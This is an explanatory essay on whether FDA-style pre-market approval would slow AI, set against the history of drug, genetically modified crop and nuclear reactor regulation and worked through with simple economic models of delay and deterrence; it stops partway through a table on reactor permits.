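# Whether pre-market approval can slow software-like general-purpose technologies such as AI

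## What pre-market approval is and what it means to slow a technology

Pre-market approval is a rule that forbids a firm to sell or release a product until an authority has reviewed the required tests and approved it. Governments apply it to new medicines, some medical devices, genetically modified crops and, in a related form, nuclear reactors. The best-known such authority, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether a new drug may be sold in the United States. Approval in these industries has often taken years. Since 2017, some lawyers, researchers and company heads have proposed a similar requirement for artificial intelligence (AI), and their critics have replied that it would slow AI as it slowed medicines. The effect on medicines may not carry over to AI, because software costs almost nothing to copy, its makers revise it constantly, and people use it in nearly every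 line of work.

### Testing joined to a veto

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls pre-market approval "approval regulation". It defines this as a regulator requiring a firm to run tests before taking a further step, such as putting a product on sale, and using the results to decide whether the firm may take that step. In medicine, for example, a firm develops a molecule and tests it on animals. It then runs trials on people, starting with basic toxicity in volunteers who do not have the disease (Phase I) and going on to safety and effect in patients (Phases II and III). The firm submits the results in a very large dossier, which the regulator reviews before deciding whether to approve the drug. After approval, the regulator can still order more trials, change the label or take the drug off the market.

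A regulator who can refuse a product can also dictate how the firm tests it, because the regulator can reject evidence from any other kind of test. The regulator's standards are usually higher than the firm's own, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would. A firm with other products in development also has a strong reason to stay in good standing with the officials who will review them.

Public debate often confuses approval with weaker rules. Under a notification rule, the firm tells the authority what it is doing and may then go ahead. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, worked this way. It required developers of certain powerful models to report test results but gave no official the power to block a release. Conformity assessment is closer to approval. The EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk uses of AI, so the provider must show before sale that the system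 meets set standards, but for many of those uses the provider assesses the system itself. The US government's current voluntary reviews also give officials no legal power to block a release, although officials may get up to 30 days with a model beforehand, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

Liability and recall apply only after a sale, when someone suffers harm and sues or an inspector finds a dangerous product and removes it. American drug law began this way. As Carpenter and Ezell recount, the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the federal government inspect drugs on the market and remove them, but sellers of ordinary medicines did not need permission; review before sale arrived in the 1930s, and proof of effectiveness became compulsory in 1962. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a report from a US research group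 critical of the technology industry, finds that the FDA's ability to act still drops sharply once a drug is in commercial use. The institute expects recall and liability to be weaker still for AI, since a claimant would have to trace the harm to one component among many from different suppliers. These rules may well make a firm more careful, but they let it choose its own release date, whereas pre-market approval makes it wait for a regulator's permission.

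### How developers make, change and supply an AI model

The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are very large collections of numbers called weights. During training, computers run the model on huge amounts of text and other data and gradually adjust the weights until the model predicts that data well. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time, takes a large data center full of specialized chips and costs so much that few organizations attempt it. Some laws and proposals therefore use a compute threshold, which means the legal duty begins once a developer has used more than a set amount of computation in training.

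Training an AI model produces a set of files. Anyone who has the files and enough chips can run the model, and copying the files costs almost nothing.

A finished model also rarely stays the same. Developers can fine-tune it, which means training it further, at a small fraction of the original cost. The original developer does this to make the model follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. A hospital supplier might fine-tune the same model to summarize patient notes, and someone hostile might fine-tune it to remove the refusals. Programmers can also extend a model without changing its weights by connecting it to a web browser or other software. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which reproduces part of the stronger model's ability without access to its weights. Each of these changes can alter the results of an evaluation, a test of what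 a model can do or how it behaves.

Most people use AI models through a company's servers. The model runs in a data center, and users receive only its answers. The company keeps the weights and can revise or withdraw the model overnight. The developer of an open-weight model instead posts the weights for anyone to download. Users can then run and modify the model on their own machines, and the developer has no practical way to recall it.

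An authority could require approval before a model is trained, used inside the company that made it, released, sold, or put to one particular use. The step it chooses is the approval point. The choice matters more for AI than for medicine because a drug that fails in trials poses little danger on the shelf, as Carpenter and Ezell observe, whereas a thief can copy an unreleased model and use it.

### The proposal for an "FDA for AI"

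Proposals to require pre-market approval for algorithms are fairly recent. Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, proposed a US agency that would approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms once their makers had shown them to be safe and effective for an intended use. Most software would not have needed approval. Under one of Tutt's sample standards, the maker of a self-driving car would have to show with 95% confidence that the car caused fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, and the agency could limit its approval to highways. The comparison with the FDA reached a wide public at a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023 (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript*). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked for a safety review like the FDA's before any system reached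 the general public. A month later Marcus (2023), in *Replies to Senate Queries*, wrote of an "FDA-like regulatory regime", with something like clinical trials for large releases and simple registration for small research ones. *Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, developed the analogy into a scheme with several approval points. It recommended requiring only notice of large training runs, but approval for foundation models (its term for models capable of a range of general tasks) and further approval for applications in critical areas. The AI Now Institute was more doubtful and called the "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. It endorsed no new agency and argued that approval suits a finished application far better than a base model, because nobody can list in advance all the harms a model without a fixed purpose might do.

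The FDA already has authority over AI in medical devices, and the AI Now Institute finds this narrow kind of approval workable. PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to require some of these devices to demonstrate competence in their intended clinical tasks. Proposals to require approval for AI in general have had less success. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson warned early on, in R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, that such a requirement would bring stagnation. Altman told senators in 2025 that a duty to vet systems before release would be "disastrous", according to Tech Policy Press's transcript of the hearing. A White House adviser revived the FDA comparison in the spring of 2026, but the draft order that followed expressly ruled out mandatory licensing,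 according to Görgen's *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (2026). President Trump still declined to sign it. Another adviser repeated in July that there would be no formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026), though bills in Congress would now let the government block a release.

### Four things that approval might slow

The critics' main objection is about speed, but "slow" is too broad a term here, partly because AI is a general-purpose technology. *General Purpose Technologies “Engines of Growth?”* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) introduced economists to this concept, which describes a technology that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Electricity and computing are the usual examples. Such a technology advances in many places at once, so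 a rule that delays it in one place may not affect the others.

Pre-market approval most plainly affects *first release*, because a finished product is put on hold until it gets permission. If work on later products continues as before, the result is a delay in the strict sense that each product arrives later but the rate of improvement stays the same.

*Progress at the research frontier* slows only if review delays work on later models. Suppose a developer needs six months to build each new model and a regulator needs three to review it. Without review, the sixth model comes out in month 36. If the developer starts on the next model while officials review the last, the sixth comes out in month 39, and the lag never grows beyond three months. But if the developer cannot start the next model until the last one is on sale, each round takes nine months and the sixth model comes out in month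 54, so the rate of progress itself has fallen. Approval can have a similar effect by deterring firms, which may drop projects or never start them because approval would cost too much or take too long.

Which of these cases describes AI depends partly on how much developers learn from release. Altman told the 2023 hearing that OpenAI releases models early to find their limits in real use, which suggests that a hold would deprive it of some knowledge. He also said the company had spent well over six months testing GPT-4 after training it. So at least one leading developer had voluntarily held a model back for a long time and went on building models.

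*Wide use*, a separate matter, is how many firms and households take up the technology, and for how much of what they do. One approval of a general model might open the way to thousands of applications, or each application might need its own approval. The essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a frontier model "could slow or stop progress across the entire economy" and might do more harm than delaying a treatment for a disease. The point about breadth is fair, since a better general model can help many industries at once. But "stop" seems too strong, because AI users can keep working with the models they already have, while a patient with an untreatable disease has nothing until the drug is approved. AI users lose the difference between the old model and the new one for as long as the hold lasts, which could be a large loss if the new model can do something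 quite new.

*Progress worldwide* may hardly change when only one country requires approval. Carpenter and Ezell expect laboratories and data centers to be drawn toward places with lighter rules, and they think common international requirements matter far more for AI than for medicines. Their own history of drug regulation complicates this a little, because European countries long had looser rules than the United States but then moved toward the American standard. A country with a big market can influence foreign firms that want to sell there, but it has much less influence over developers who don't.

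The following sections treat these four meanings separately because evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence of another. For example, a drug that reached patients three years late is proof of a delayed release, but it is harder to determine whether pharmacology as a whole advanced more slowly.

### The features that made long delays possible

Four features of the older industries might explain why approval could delay their products for so long. The product was fixed, so a decision about it stayed valid. An identifiable applicant had to file the papers and answer for them. The physical tests were slow because bodies and crops take time to respond. The state controlled the point of sale, so it could keep unapproved products from buyers.

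Carpenter and Ezell give a longer list, drawn from medicine, of the conditions that allow approval regulation to work at all. It partly overlaps with the four features.

| Condition in Carpenter and Ezell | How medicine meets it | Nearest feature |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator can identify the regulated unit | The law defines what counts as a new drug, usually a molecule | Fixed product |
| The regulator can identify the firms | High costs and patent claims make developers well known | Identifiable applicant |
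| Tests can identify and measure the risks | Doctors know the main harms, such as liver damage, and how to measure them | Slow physical tests |
| The regulator can see that testing takes place | Firms register drugs under study, and hospitals and funders watch the trials | Slow physical tests |
| The regulator can see development and marketing | Insurers and licensed prescribers leave little room for an unapproved drug | Control at the point of sale |
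| Industry and social institutions support all of the above | The number of firms is manageable, and the medical professions enforce their own standards | Identifiable applicant; control at the point of sale |

The biggest mismatch concerns testing. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether tests can measure the risks and whether the regulator can see them happen, but none of their six conditions requires the tests to take long. An agency could meet all six and delay a product by only a week, if a week were enough to test it. An agency may also hold a product for a long time and learn little if nobody knows which tests would settle the matter.

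In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell saw enforcement and the lack of established measures of catastrophic risk as the greatest obstacles to pre-market approval for frontier AI. They did not call these obstacles permanent, since drug regulation took most of a century to develop. They also noted that AI already came close to meeting one condition for pre-market approval, because the developers of the largest models were few and mostly well known, and training on that scale is hard to hide from the companies that supply the computing power.

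## How a requirement to get approval turns into delay

Much of the delay that approval causes occurs before any official reads the application. According to Carpenter and Ezell, the main burden of approval regulation is the experiments a firm must run beforehand, and the agency's own decision is a lesser one. The total delay comes from required testing, official review, work repeated after a refusal, and deterrence.

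### Testing, review, repetition and deterrence

Required testing adds delay only where it goes beyond what the firm would have done anyway. A rule requiring only the tests that OpenAI chose to run on GPT-4 would have delayed its release very little, but requiring different tests could have delayed it much more.

Official review is the stage of approval that a government can most easily shorten with money. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug firms a fee for each application, and the agency agreed to spend the proceeds on 600 new examiners. It also promised that by 1997 it would review 90% of standard new drugs within 12 months and 90% of priority drugs within six. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) reports that review times fell appreciably afterward, but the time firms spent on clinical trials did not. Firms had good reason to accept the fee, since,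 by the FDA's estimate, each extra month on the market might earn them an average of $10 million per drug.

A refusal sends the firm back to an earlier step. Suppose that testing takes three months and review takes one, and that officials refuse a third of applications in each round and make those firms repeat all the testing. The average product then needs one and a half rounds of testing and review, so the average wait is six months rather than four.

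Deterrence is harder to measure than delay because a deterred product has no approval time to record. Carpenter and Ting had reliable records for 16,723 drugs that had reached human trials. Firms had submitted 2,789 of them, about one in six, to the FDA, and had abandoned the others or left them without a decision. Many of those drugs presumably did not work, so the count doesn't show how many firms dropped because of the approval requirement. It also omits projects that firms considered but never began.

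### How a veto changes what firms test and submit

Carpenter and Ting built a mathematical model of a firm that decides what to submit to a regulator. The firm knows somewhat more about its product than the regulator does, and the regulator demands higher quality than the firm would. At each step, the firm can submit the product, withdraw it or run a test. It can run at most two tests, and their results are public. Tests and applications cost money.

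A example with invented numbers shows how delay arises. Suppose one kind of product has an expected success rate of 33%, another has 17%, and the regulator requires at least 35%. One successful test raises the estimate to 43% for the better kind, which is enough, and to 29% for the worse kind, which is not. The regulator sees the test result but cannot see which kind of product it has. If half of all products are the better kind, those with one success average 38%, and the regulator can approve them all. If only a fifth are, the average is 33%, and the regulator may refuse every application that rests on a single success. Firms with the better kind must then run a second test, even though they already had reason to believe their products were good enough.

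In Carpenter and Ting's model, a regulator is more likely to delay good products by mistake when it starts with less confidence in them. An agency new to frontier AI would have no long record of which models turned out well, so it might start with little confidence and ask for a lot of evidence even from developers of safe models.

Slower review does not necessarily improve safety. Carpenter and Ting compared FDA approvals over about 25 years and found that shorter review times were associated with fewer bad approvals. The association was statistically clear on only one of their two measures, which counted a drug as a likely mistake if it never entered five or more other rich countries' markets. They acknowledge that better methods of detecting hazards might explain the association.

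*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models how much a firm will test a product when a regulator can veto it. The firm pays for research continuously, and everyone sees the results and revises the probability that the product is good. If the probability rises to the approval standard, the regulator approves the product. If it falls to a lower limit, the firm gives up because further research no longer seems worth the money.

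A regulator who had to decide immediately would approve a product whenever its expected benefit outweighed its expected harm. If a bad product does three times as much harm as a good one does good, the regulator would approve only if the product had more than a 75% chance of being good. But a regulator who can wait for more evidence will require a higher probability, because the firm pays for the research. The firm then gives up sooner, because approval has become more expensive.

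Good and bad news must balance on average, so the chance that a product reaches the regulator's approval threshold before the firm gives up is (starting probability − quitting threshold) ÷ (approval threshold − quitting threshold). As an invented example, suppose a product starts at 50%, the firm gives up at 10% and the regulator approves at 75%. About 62% of such products win approval. If the regulator raises its threshold to 90% and the firm still gives up at 10%, 50% do. If the firm also starts giving up at 20%, the figure falls to 43%. Henry and Ottaviani prove that firms give up sooner when the approval standard rises, but they don't supply the numbers used here.

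They also compare three arrangements that roughly follow the history of American drug law. In the earliest, the firm makes a single take-it-or-leave-it request. After 1938 the FDA could respond to a request by demanding more evidence, and after 1962 it could commit to a standard before research began. The approval standard is highest under the second arrangement, and the firm gives up earliest. A regulator that commits in advance chooses a more lenient standard, because a reachable target keeps the firm testing, and both are better off than under open-ended demands. An AI regulator without settled tests would find it hard to announce a standard in advance, and might keep asking for more evaluations.

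Whether the veto is worth having depends largely on the cost of research. If research were free and nobody minded waiting, a regulator with a fixed standard would make no mistakes. Once research is expensive enough, Henry and Ottaviani find that society does better under the single take-it-or-leave-it request, because a stronger veto leads firms to abandon too many good products. An AI approval rule would therefore deter firms much less if tests were cheap. Their analysis also treats approval as irreversible, which fits an open-weight release much better than a model on a company's servers.

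### When waiting kills a project

A simple condition captures the investor's side of the problem. A project is worth starting only if

p · V · e^(−rT) > C

where p is the chance of approval, V is the value of the finished product on the day it goes on sale, r is the yearly discount rate, T is the number of years until that day, and C is the cost, paid at the start. The term e^(−rT) shrinks the value of money that arrives later.

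Suppose that a product will be worth 1,000 when it is approved, the discount rate is 10% a year, compounded continuously, approval is certain and the project costs 500. If the wait is ten years, the product is worth 368 today, so the firm drops the project. If the wait is one month, it is worth 992, and the firm goes ahead. The firm breaks even if the wait is just under seven years.

When the wait is short, the chance of refusal matters much more than the delay. A one-month wait costs this investor less than 1% of the product's value, but a fall in the chance of approval from 100% to 90% costs 10%, as much as waiting a little over a year. A fast but unpredictable regulator could therefore deter more AI projects than a slower, predictable one.

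Cancer research provides evidence that long waits discourage private investment. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) relies on the fact that a cancer trial usually has to show that patients live longer, which takes many more years when the disease is at an early stage. A private firm funded a 3-year trial in patients with advanced prostate cancer, while the National Cancer Institute funded an 18-year trial in patients with localized prostate cancer. From 1973 to 2011, nearly 12,000 trials were open to patients whose cancer had spread, compared with just over 6,000 for patients with localized cancer, even though localized cancers are much more survivable.

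Budish and colleagues tested whether early cancers got less research because scientists had fewer promising ideas for treating them. Among cancers for which the FDA accepts an earlier sign of success than survival, longer survival was not associated with less research. The overall link between longer survival and less research was also stronger in privately funded trials than in publicly funded ones. They estimate that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the longer waits.

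This is good evidence that a wait of many years can stop projects, although some of the missing money may have gone into late-stage drugs rather than leaving cancer research. The study provides little evidence about waits of weeks. Patents also made the waits in this study more expensive than discounting alone would. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and firms usually file at discovery, so each year of trials uses up a year of protected sales.

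### A later curve with the same slope

Suppose that the capability of the best AI model, on some agreed measure, doubles every 120 days, and that a regulator holds every finished model for D days. On day t, developers have reached a level proportional to 2^(t/120), while the public has the model that developers finished D days earlier, at 2^((t−D)/120). The public's level is therefore 2^(−D/120) times the developers' level, a ratio that doesn't change over time. The hold delays the public's access to each level of capability by D days, but the capability of the models available to the public still doubles every 120 days.

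If frontier capability doubles every four months, a 30-day hold leaves the public a quarter of a doubling behind, with about 84% of the frontier's capability. A one-year hold leaves the public three doublings behind, with about one-eighth of the frontier's capability. These figures are illustrative, since no single measure of capability doubles so regularly, but they show that even a long hold can be purely a delay.

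The derivation assumes that developers keep working at the same pace during the hold. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason to expect this. In its economic model, rival laboratories each gain from arriving first, and safety audits that set no limit on speed do not slow the race because they do not remove that gain. A hold of equal length for everyone would probably have a similar result, since it would not change who arrives first.

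### What turns a delay into a slowdown

The approval delay stays constant only if the agency reviews models as fast as developers submit them. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year and the agency can review 15. The backlog grows each year by five models, which take four months to review, so a model submitted at the end of the first year waits four months and one submitted at the end of the second waits eight. The public receives three models for every four that developers finish, so the models available to the public improve at three-quarters of their former speed, even if research inside the laboratories continues as before.

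An agency could hire more reviewers, as the FDA did, or review the most capable models first and let minor ones wait. A legal deadline would also end the queue. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposed framework under which CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, would evaluate models before release but could not block them. Developers could release a model if the center missed its deadline. With the numbers above, however, developers would release five models a year without a completed evaluation.

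The stage at which developers need approval matters as much as how long they wait for it. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, defines "pacing" as moderating when developers create AI above a given level of capability. Requiring approval before training could do this, but delaying the release of a finished model does not. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that governments might first require notice of large training runs, then risk assessments, and eventually permission for particular runs.

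Suppose each doubling of capability takes one 120-day round of development, and officials take 30 days to approve each round before it starts. If the developer can do nothing useful while waiting, each doubling takes 150 days, and the public falls another 30 days behind where it would have been without the approval requirement every round.

| Rule (illustrative figures) | Public's lag after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
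|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day hold on each finished model | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| 30-day wait before each 120-day round | 73 days | 146 days | 365 days |
| Queue with 20 submissions a year and capacity for 15 | 91 days | 183 days | 456 days |

The middle row overstates the likely effect, because a developer could file early or prepare data while waiting. Requiring approval before internal use could also slow research, because developers use their best models to help build the next ones and would have to wait to use each new model. If approval were required only before public release, they could keep using the model internally during the review.

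Lost revenue can also cut into research, and because these products have short lives, even a short hold is expensive. A 30-day hold takes 25% of a four-month product life, while a one-year hold takes only about 8% of a twelve-year life. In the investment example, a month's wait reduced a product's value from 1,000 to 992. If the product sells evenly over four months and loses one of them, its value falls to about 744. The hold would then stop a project that costs 800 and would otherwise have gone ahead, so a wait much shorter than a drug trial can still deter investment.

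However, the developer loses that month only if a better model still replaces its product on the original date. If officials also hold the successor and every rival for 30 days, the product is both released and replaced a month late, so it keeps its full four months on the market. The developer does lose the month when competitors abroad, or developers the rule doesn't cover, can release on their usual schedule.

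A cut in research spending need not slow progress in proportion. Gan models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Halving the share of a laboratory's computing power that goes to research, from 50% to 25%, lengthens this period from 18 months to only 22.1. At any given level of capability, research with half the computing power still proceeds at about 71% of the pace. The laboratory's total computing power also doubles every six months, so a laboratory that progresses more slowly has more computing power when it reaches each later stage. Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, and computing power may grow more slowly during a costly hold, because a developer that has lost a quarter of its sales may also buy fewer chips.

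## How approval delayed drugs, genetically modified crops and nuclear reactors

Drugs, genetically modified crops and nuclear reactors have all waited years for approval, but in each case some of the delay would have happened under any rules. New medicines became harder to discover, many Europeans did not want modified food, and reactors ran far over budget.

### Drugs

American drug law offers the clearest evidence because Congress tightened it sharply in 1962, and economists could compare the years before and after. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a firm had to apply to the FDA with evidence that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it if the FDA did not reject the application within 60 days. Congress rewrote these rules after thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, most of them in Europe.

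*Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) describes what the new law changed. The law required proof that a drug was effective, and it made firms submit animal results and a trial plan before testing a drug in people. It also gave the FDA power over firms' advertising claims. Finally, it ended automatic approval after 60 days, so a drug stayed off the market if officials took no action.

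Grabowski and colleagues estimated from the crude data available that the average time between a firm's application and the FDA's approval rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. Firms introduced 233 new chemical entities, meaning drugs based on a compound that nobody had sold before, in the five years to 1961, but only 93 in the next five years and 76 in the five after that. In the 1950s about a third of the compounds that firms tested on people reached the market, but by the early 1970s fewer than a tenth did.

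The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the law's effect in 1973. He built a statistical model of how the number of new drugs had followed demand before 1962, using measures such as prescriptions and spending on doctors. He used it to forecast how many new drugs firms would have introduced after 1962 under the old law. Firms introduced far fewer than he forecast, and Peltzman attributed the whole gap to the new law. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a magazine profile, he concluded that the law had halved the number of new drugs each year and doubled the cost of developing one, without reducing the proportion of new drugs that were ineffective. He put the net cost at $300–400 million a year in illness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

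The FDA first replied that the decline was illusory because firms were still introducing about as many important drugs as before. Most academic lists of important drugs contradict this, and new drugs' share of total drug sales fell about as steeply as their number, from 20% to 5.5%. The agency then argued that researchers had already made the easier discoveries, and pointed to similar declines in England, France and Germany. Another economist, Stanley Lebergott, told a Senate committee that thalidomide would have made doctors and firms more cautious even if the FDA's whole staff had "gone fishing". Safety tests had also become more sophisticated and expensive, and firms would have run many of them anyway to protect themselves from lawsuits. Peltzman's model could not separate the effects of these causes from those of the law, as Grabowski and colleagues point out, so his estimate was probably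 too high.

Comparing the United States with Britain can separate some of these explanations, because British firms worked with the same science and had lived through the same disaster, but under looser laws. Britain began to review the safety of drugs before sale only in 1963, and it did not require formal proof that they worked until 1971. *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) found that from 1962 to 1971, nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States. This is good evidence that American patients waited longer for new drugs or went without them, but it does not show whether American research had become less productive.

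Grabowski and colleagues divided the number of new drugs that each country's industry discovered and introduced by what that industry had spent on research about five years earlier.

| Period | New drugs per $1 million of research, United States | New drugs per $1 million of research, United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
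| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the productivity of drug research fell by a factor of almost six in the United States and almost three in Britain. If the British decline shows what would have happened in the United States without the 1962 law, the law roughly halved American productivity. A fuller statistical analysis gave a similar result, with the law raising the average cost of a new drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 and accounting for more than a third of the total increase.

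Grabowski and colleagues designed this estimate to be cautious. The American law probably made British research less productive too, because British firms also wanted to sell in the United States, but the researchers attributed the entire British decline to other causes. British productivity fell by more than half in the early 1970s, after Britain introduced its own requirement to prove effectiveness. The estimate's main weakness is that the British figures cover only two years before 1962, so an unusual 1960 or 1961 would distort the comparison.

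The 1962 law seems to have caused a slowdown as well as a delay, since the industry got about half as many new drugs from the same spending. The law may also have deterred smaller firms. Grabowski and Vernon's *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* found that innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies as its costs and risks rose.

Most of the extra time came before firms applied for approval. According to a critical account from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, developing a drug took a couple of years in the early 1960s and most of a decade by 1976. Slower FDA review explains only about 20 months of that increase. Longer testing presumably explains most of the rest, although firms would have done some of that testing without the law.

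New drugs still tended to reach Britain first after the difference in law had ended. *The drug lag*, a later comparison covering 1977 to 1987, found that 114 new drugs reached Britain first and 41 reached the United States first. Britain's lead was longest for respiratory drugs, at 5.1 years, and shortest for drugs against infections, at 0.8 years. A trial can show within days or weeks whether a drug has cured an infection, so this pattern is consistent with the idea that slow tests cause long delays. Cancer drugs fit that idea less well, because cancer trials are among the slowest and Britain's lead was only 2.9 years.

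After Congress authorized user fees in 1992, the FDA's median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to the US Government Accountability Office. The FDA now aims to decide on most standard new drugs within ten months of accepting an application for review, and on priority drugs within six.

For drugs that firms first tested on people between 1995 and 2007, *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) estimated that firms took an average of about 81 months from starting human trials to applying to the FDA for approval, and that approval took another 16 months. If the FDA had decided instantly, the whole process would have been only about a sixth shorter.

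### Genetically modified crops

For crops, governments approve a particular genetic change, such as one that makes maize resistant to an insect. The applicant, usually a large seed company, has to grow the plant in field trials over several seasons and show that food made from it is safe. In the European Union, scientists assess the risks and the member governments then vote. A crop approved for import as food or animal feed needs separate permission to be grown there.

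From October 1998 to May 2004, the EU approved no new genetically modified crops. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared in June 1999 that they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labeling and tracing modified food. The EU's scientific committees had already given favorable opinions on several of the waiting crops, so slow testing did not cause the halt. A World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed its decisions. The halt almost entirely held up finished products, and for most of that time applicants could not know when it would end.

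The technology spread quickly elsewhere. Farmers worldwide planted about 28 million hectares of modified crops in 1998 and 81 million in 2004, according to ISAAA, a group that promotes crop biotechnology. But Europe's position influenced some decisions abroad. In 2004 Monsanto, then the leading developer of modified crops, shelved a herbicide-tolerant wheat, partly because North American farmers feared losing customers in Europe and Japan.

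Europe still rarely approved modified crops for cultivation after the halt. The German company BASF applied in 1996 to grow a potato with altered starch for industrial use. It received approval in 2010, stopped selling the potato in Europe in 2012, and moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States. More testing could not have made the 14-year wait worthwhile for BASF, because too few buyers wanted the potato by the time the company could sell it.

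The usual figures for the cost of getting a genetically modified crop approved come from the industry. CropLife International, a trade association for the large seed and pesticide companies, commissioned two surveys of what its members spend to bring a new genetic trait to market.

| Survey | Average total cost | Regulatory cost | Time from discovery to sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips McDougall, 2011 | $136 million | $35 million | 13 years |
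| AgbioInvestor, 2022 | $115 million | $43 million | 16.5 years |

In the later survey, regulatory work took about half of the time but less than two-fifths of the money. At the 10% discount rate in the earlier investment example, an eight-year wait cuts the value of a finished product by more than half, so the delay may well have deterred companies more than the fees and studies did. The companies supplied the survey figures and have an interest in lighter rules. The totals also include approval in many countries, because a company needs permission wherever farmers will sell the harvest. Some regulatory studies run alongside ordinary plant breeding, so abolishing them would not save the full eight years.

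The EU has since loosened its rules for some gene-edited plants, whose DNA breeders alter at chosen points. The existing law dates from 2001, before the main editing techniques were invented. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that it covered gene-edited plants, so a small edit could require the same authorization as adding a gene from another species. The European Commission proposed new rules in 2023, and the European Parliament and member governments adopted them on June 17, 2026. The rules entered into force on July 16, 2026, but will apply only from July 17, 2028, so breeders will have waited ten years from the court's ruling for a lighter procedure.

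The new law sorts these plants into two categories by the kind of change breeders made. According to the European Commission, category 1 plants have changes similar to those produced by conventional breeding. Once an authority has verified this, the law treats them like conventional plants. Plants with more complex changes fall into category 2 and still need a risk assessment, authorization and labeling. The Commission has not yet decided exactly what breeders must submit to prove that a plant belongs in category 1.

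This reform also weakens control over what reaches the market. Safe Food Advocacy Europe, a consumer group quoted in AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026), complains that category 1 plants will be undetectable and untraceable. If no laboratory test can tell an edited plant from a conventional one, officials will rely heavily on breeders and importers to declare which plants are edited.

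### Nuclear reactors

Under the traditional American procedure, the utility that will own a reactor must get a construction permit before building it and an operating license before running it. The company that designs the reactor can also ask the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to certify a standard design, so that officials don't have to examine it again at every site.

Licensing became much slower in the 1970s. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, had not properly considered environmental effects in its rules for plants such as Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. The commission issued very few licenses over the next year and a half while it carried out fuller environmental reviews. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped issuing operating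 licenses for about a year. It then required changes to plants already under construction. Builders had to alter finished work while paying interest on borrowed money, and these alterations could delay a plant for much longer than the NRC took to write the rule that required them.

However, demand for electricity had weakened before the accident at Three Mile Island. American electricity use had grown by about 7% a year for decades, but it grew much more slowly after the oil shock of 1973. Utilities were cancelling reactors well before the accident, and they never completed any that they ordered between 1975 and 1978.

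Research on construction costs also finds that regulation was only one cause of the industry's decline. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the rise in American plants' costs between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules explained only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings, the thick structures around reactors. These causes overlap, since changes to safety rules can create more work for engineers and supervisors.

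Licensing and construction are easier to tell apart in later projects, because the NRC introduced a combined license that settles most questions before building starts. It issued such licenses for 14 large reactors between 2012 and 2018, and utilities have finished only two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Vogtle's owners applied in 2008 and received their license in 2012. Construction took until 2023 for one reactor and 2024 for the other, and the total cost more than doubled to over $30 billion. The owners of two reactors in South Carolina abandoned them half-built in 2017. Utilities had licenses for the other ten but didn't start building them, largely because natural gas was cheap and electricity demand was flat.

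Getting a new kind of reactor approved can be slow and expensive. NuScale, an American developer of small reactors, applied for certification of its first design in December 2016. NRC staff finished their technical review in August 2020, but the agency then had to issue the certification as a formal regulation, which did not take effect until February 2023. NuScale has said it spent over $500 million and more than two million hours of labor preparing the application, although it would have needed much of that engineering to build the reactor anyway.

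Even with a certified design, NuScale and a group of Utah utilities cancelled their planned plant in November 2023. The expected price of its power had risen by more than half, and too few towns had agreed to buy it. NuScale had also raised the output of each reactor from 50 to 77 megawatts, and the larger version needed its own approval, which it received in May 2025.

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. The agency has since issued at least three construction permits.

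| Plant | Application | Permit | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|---|
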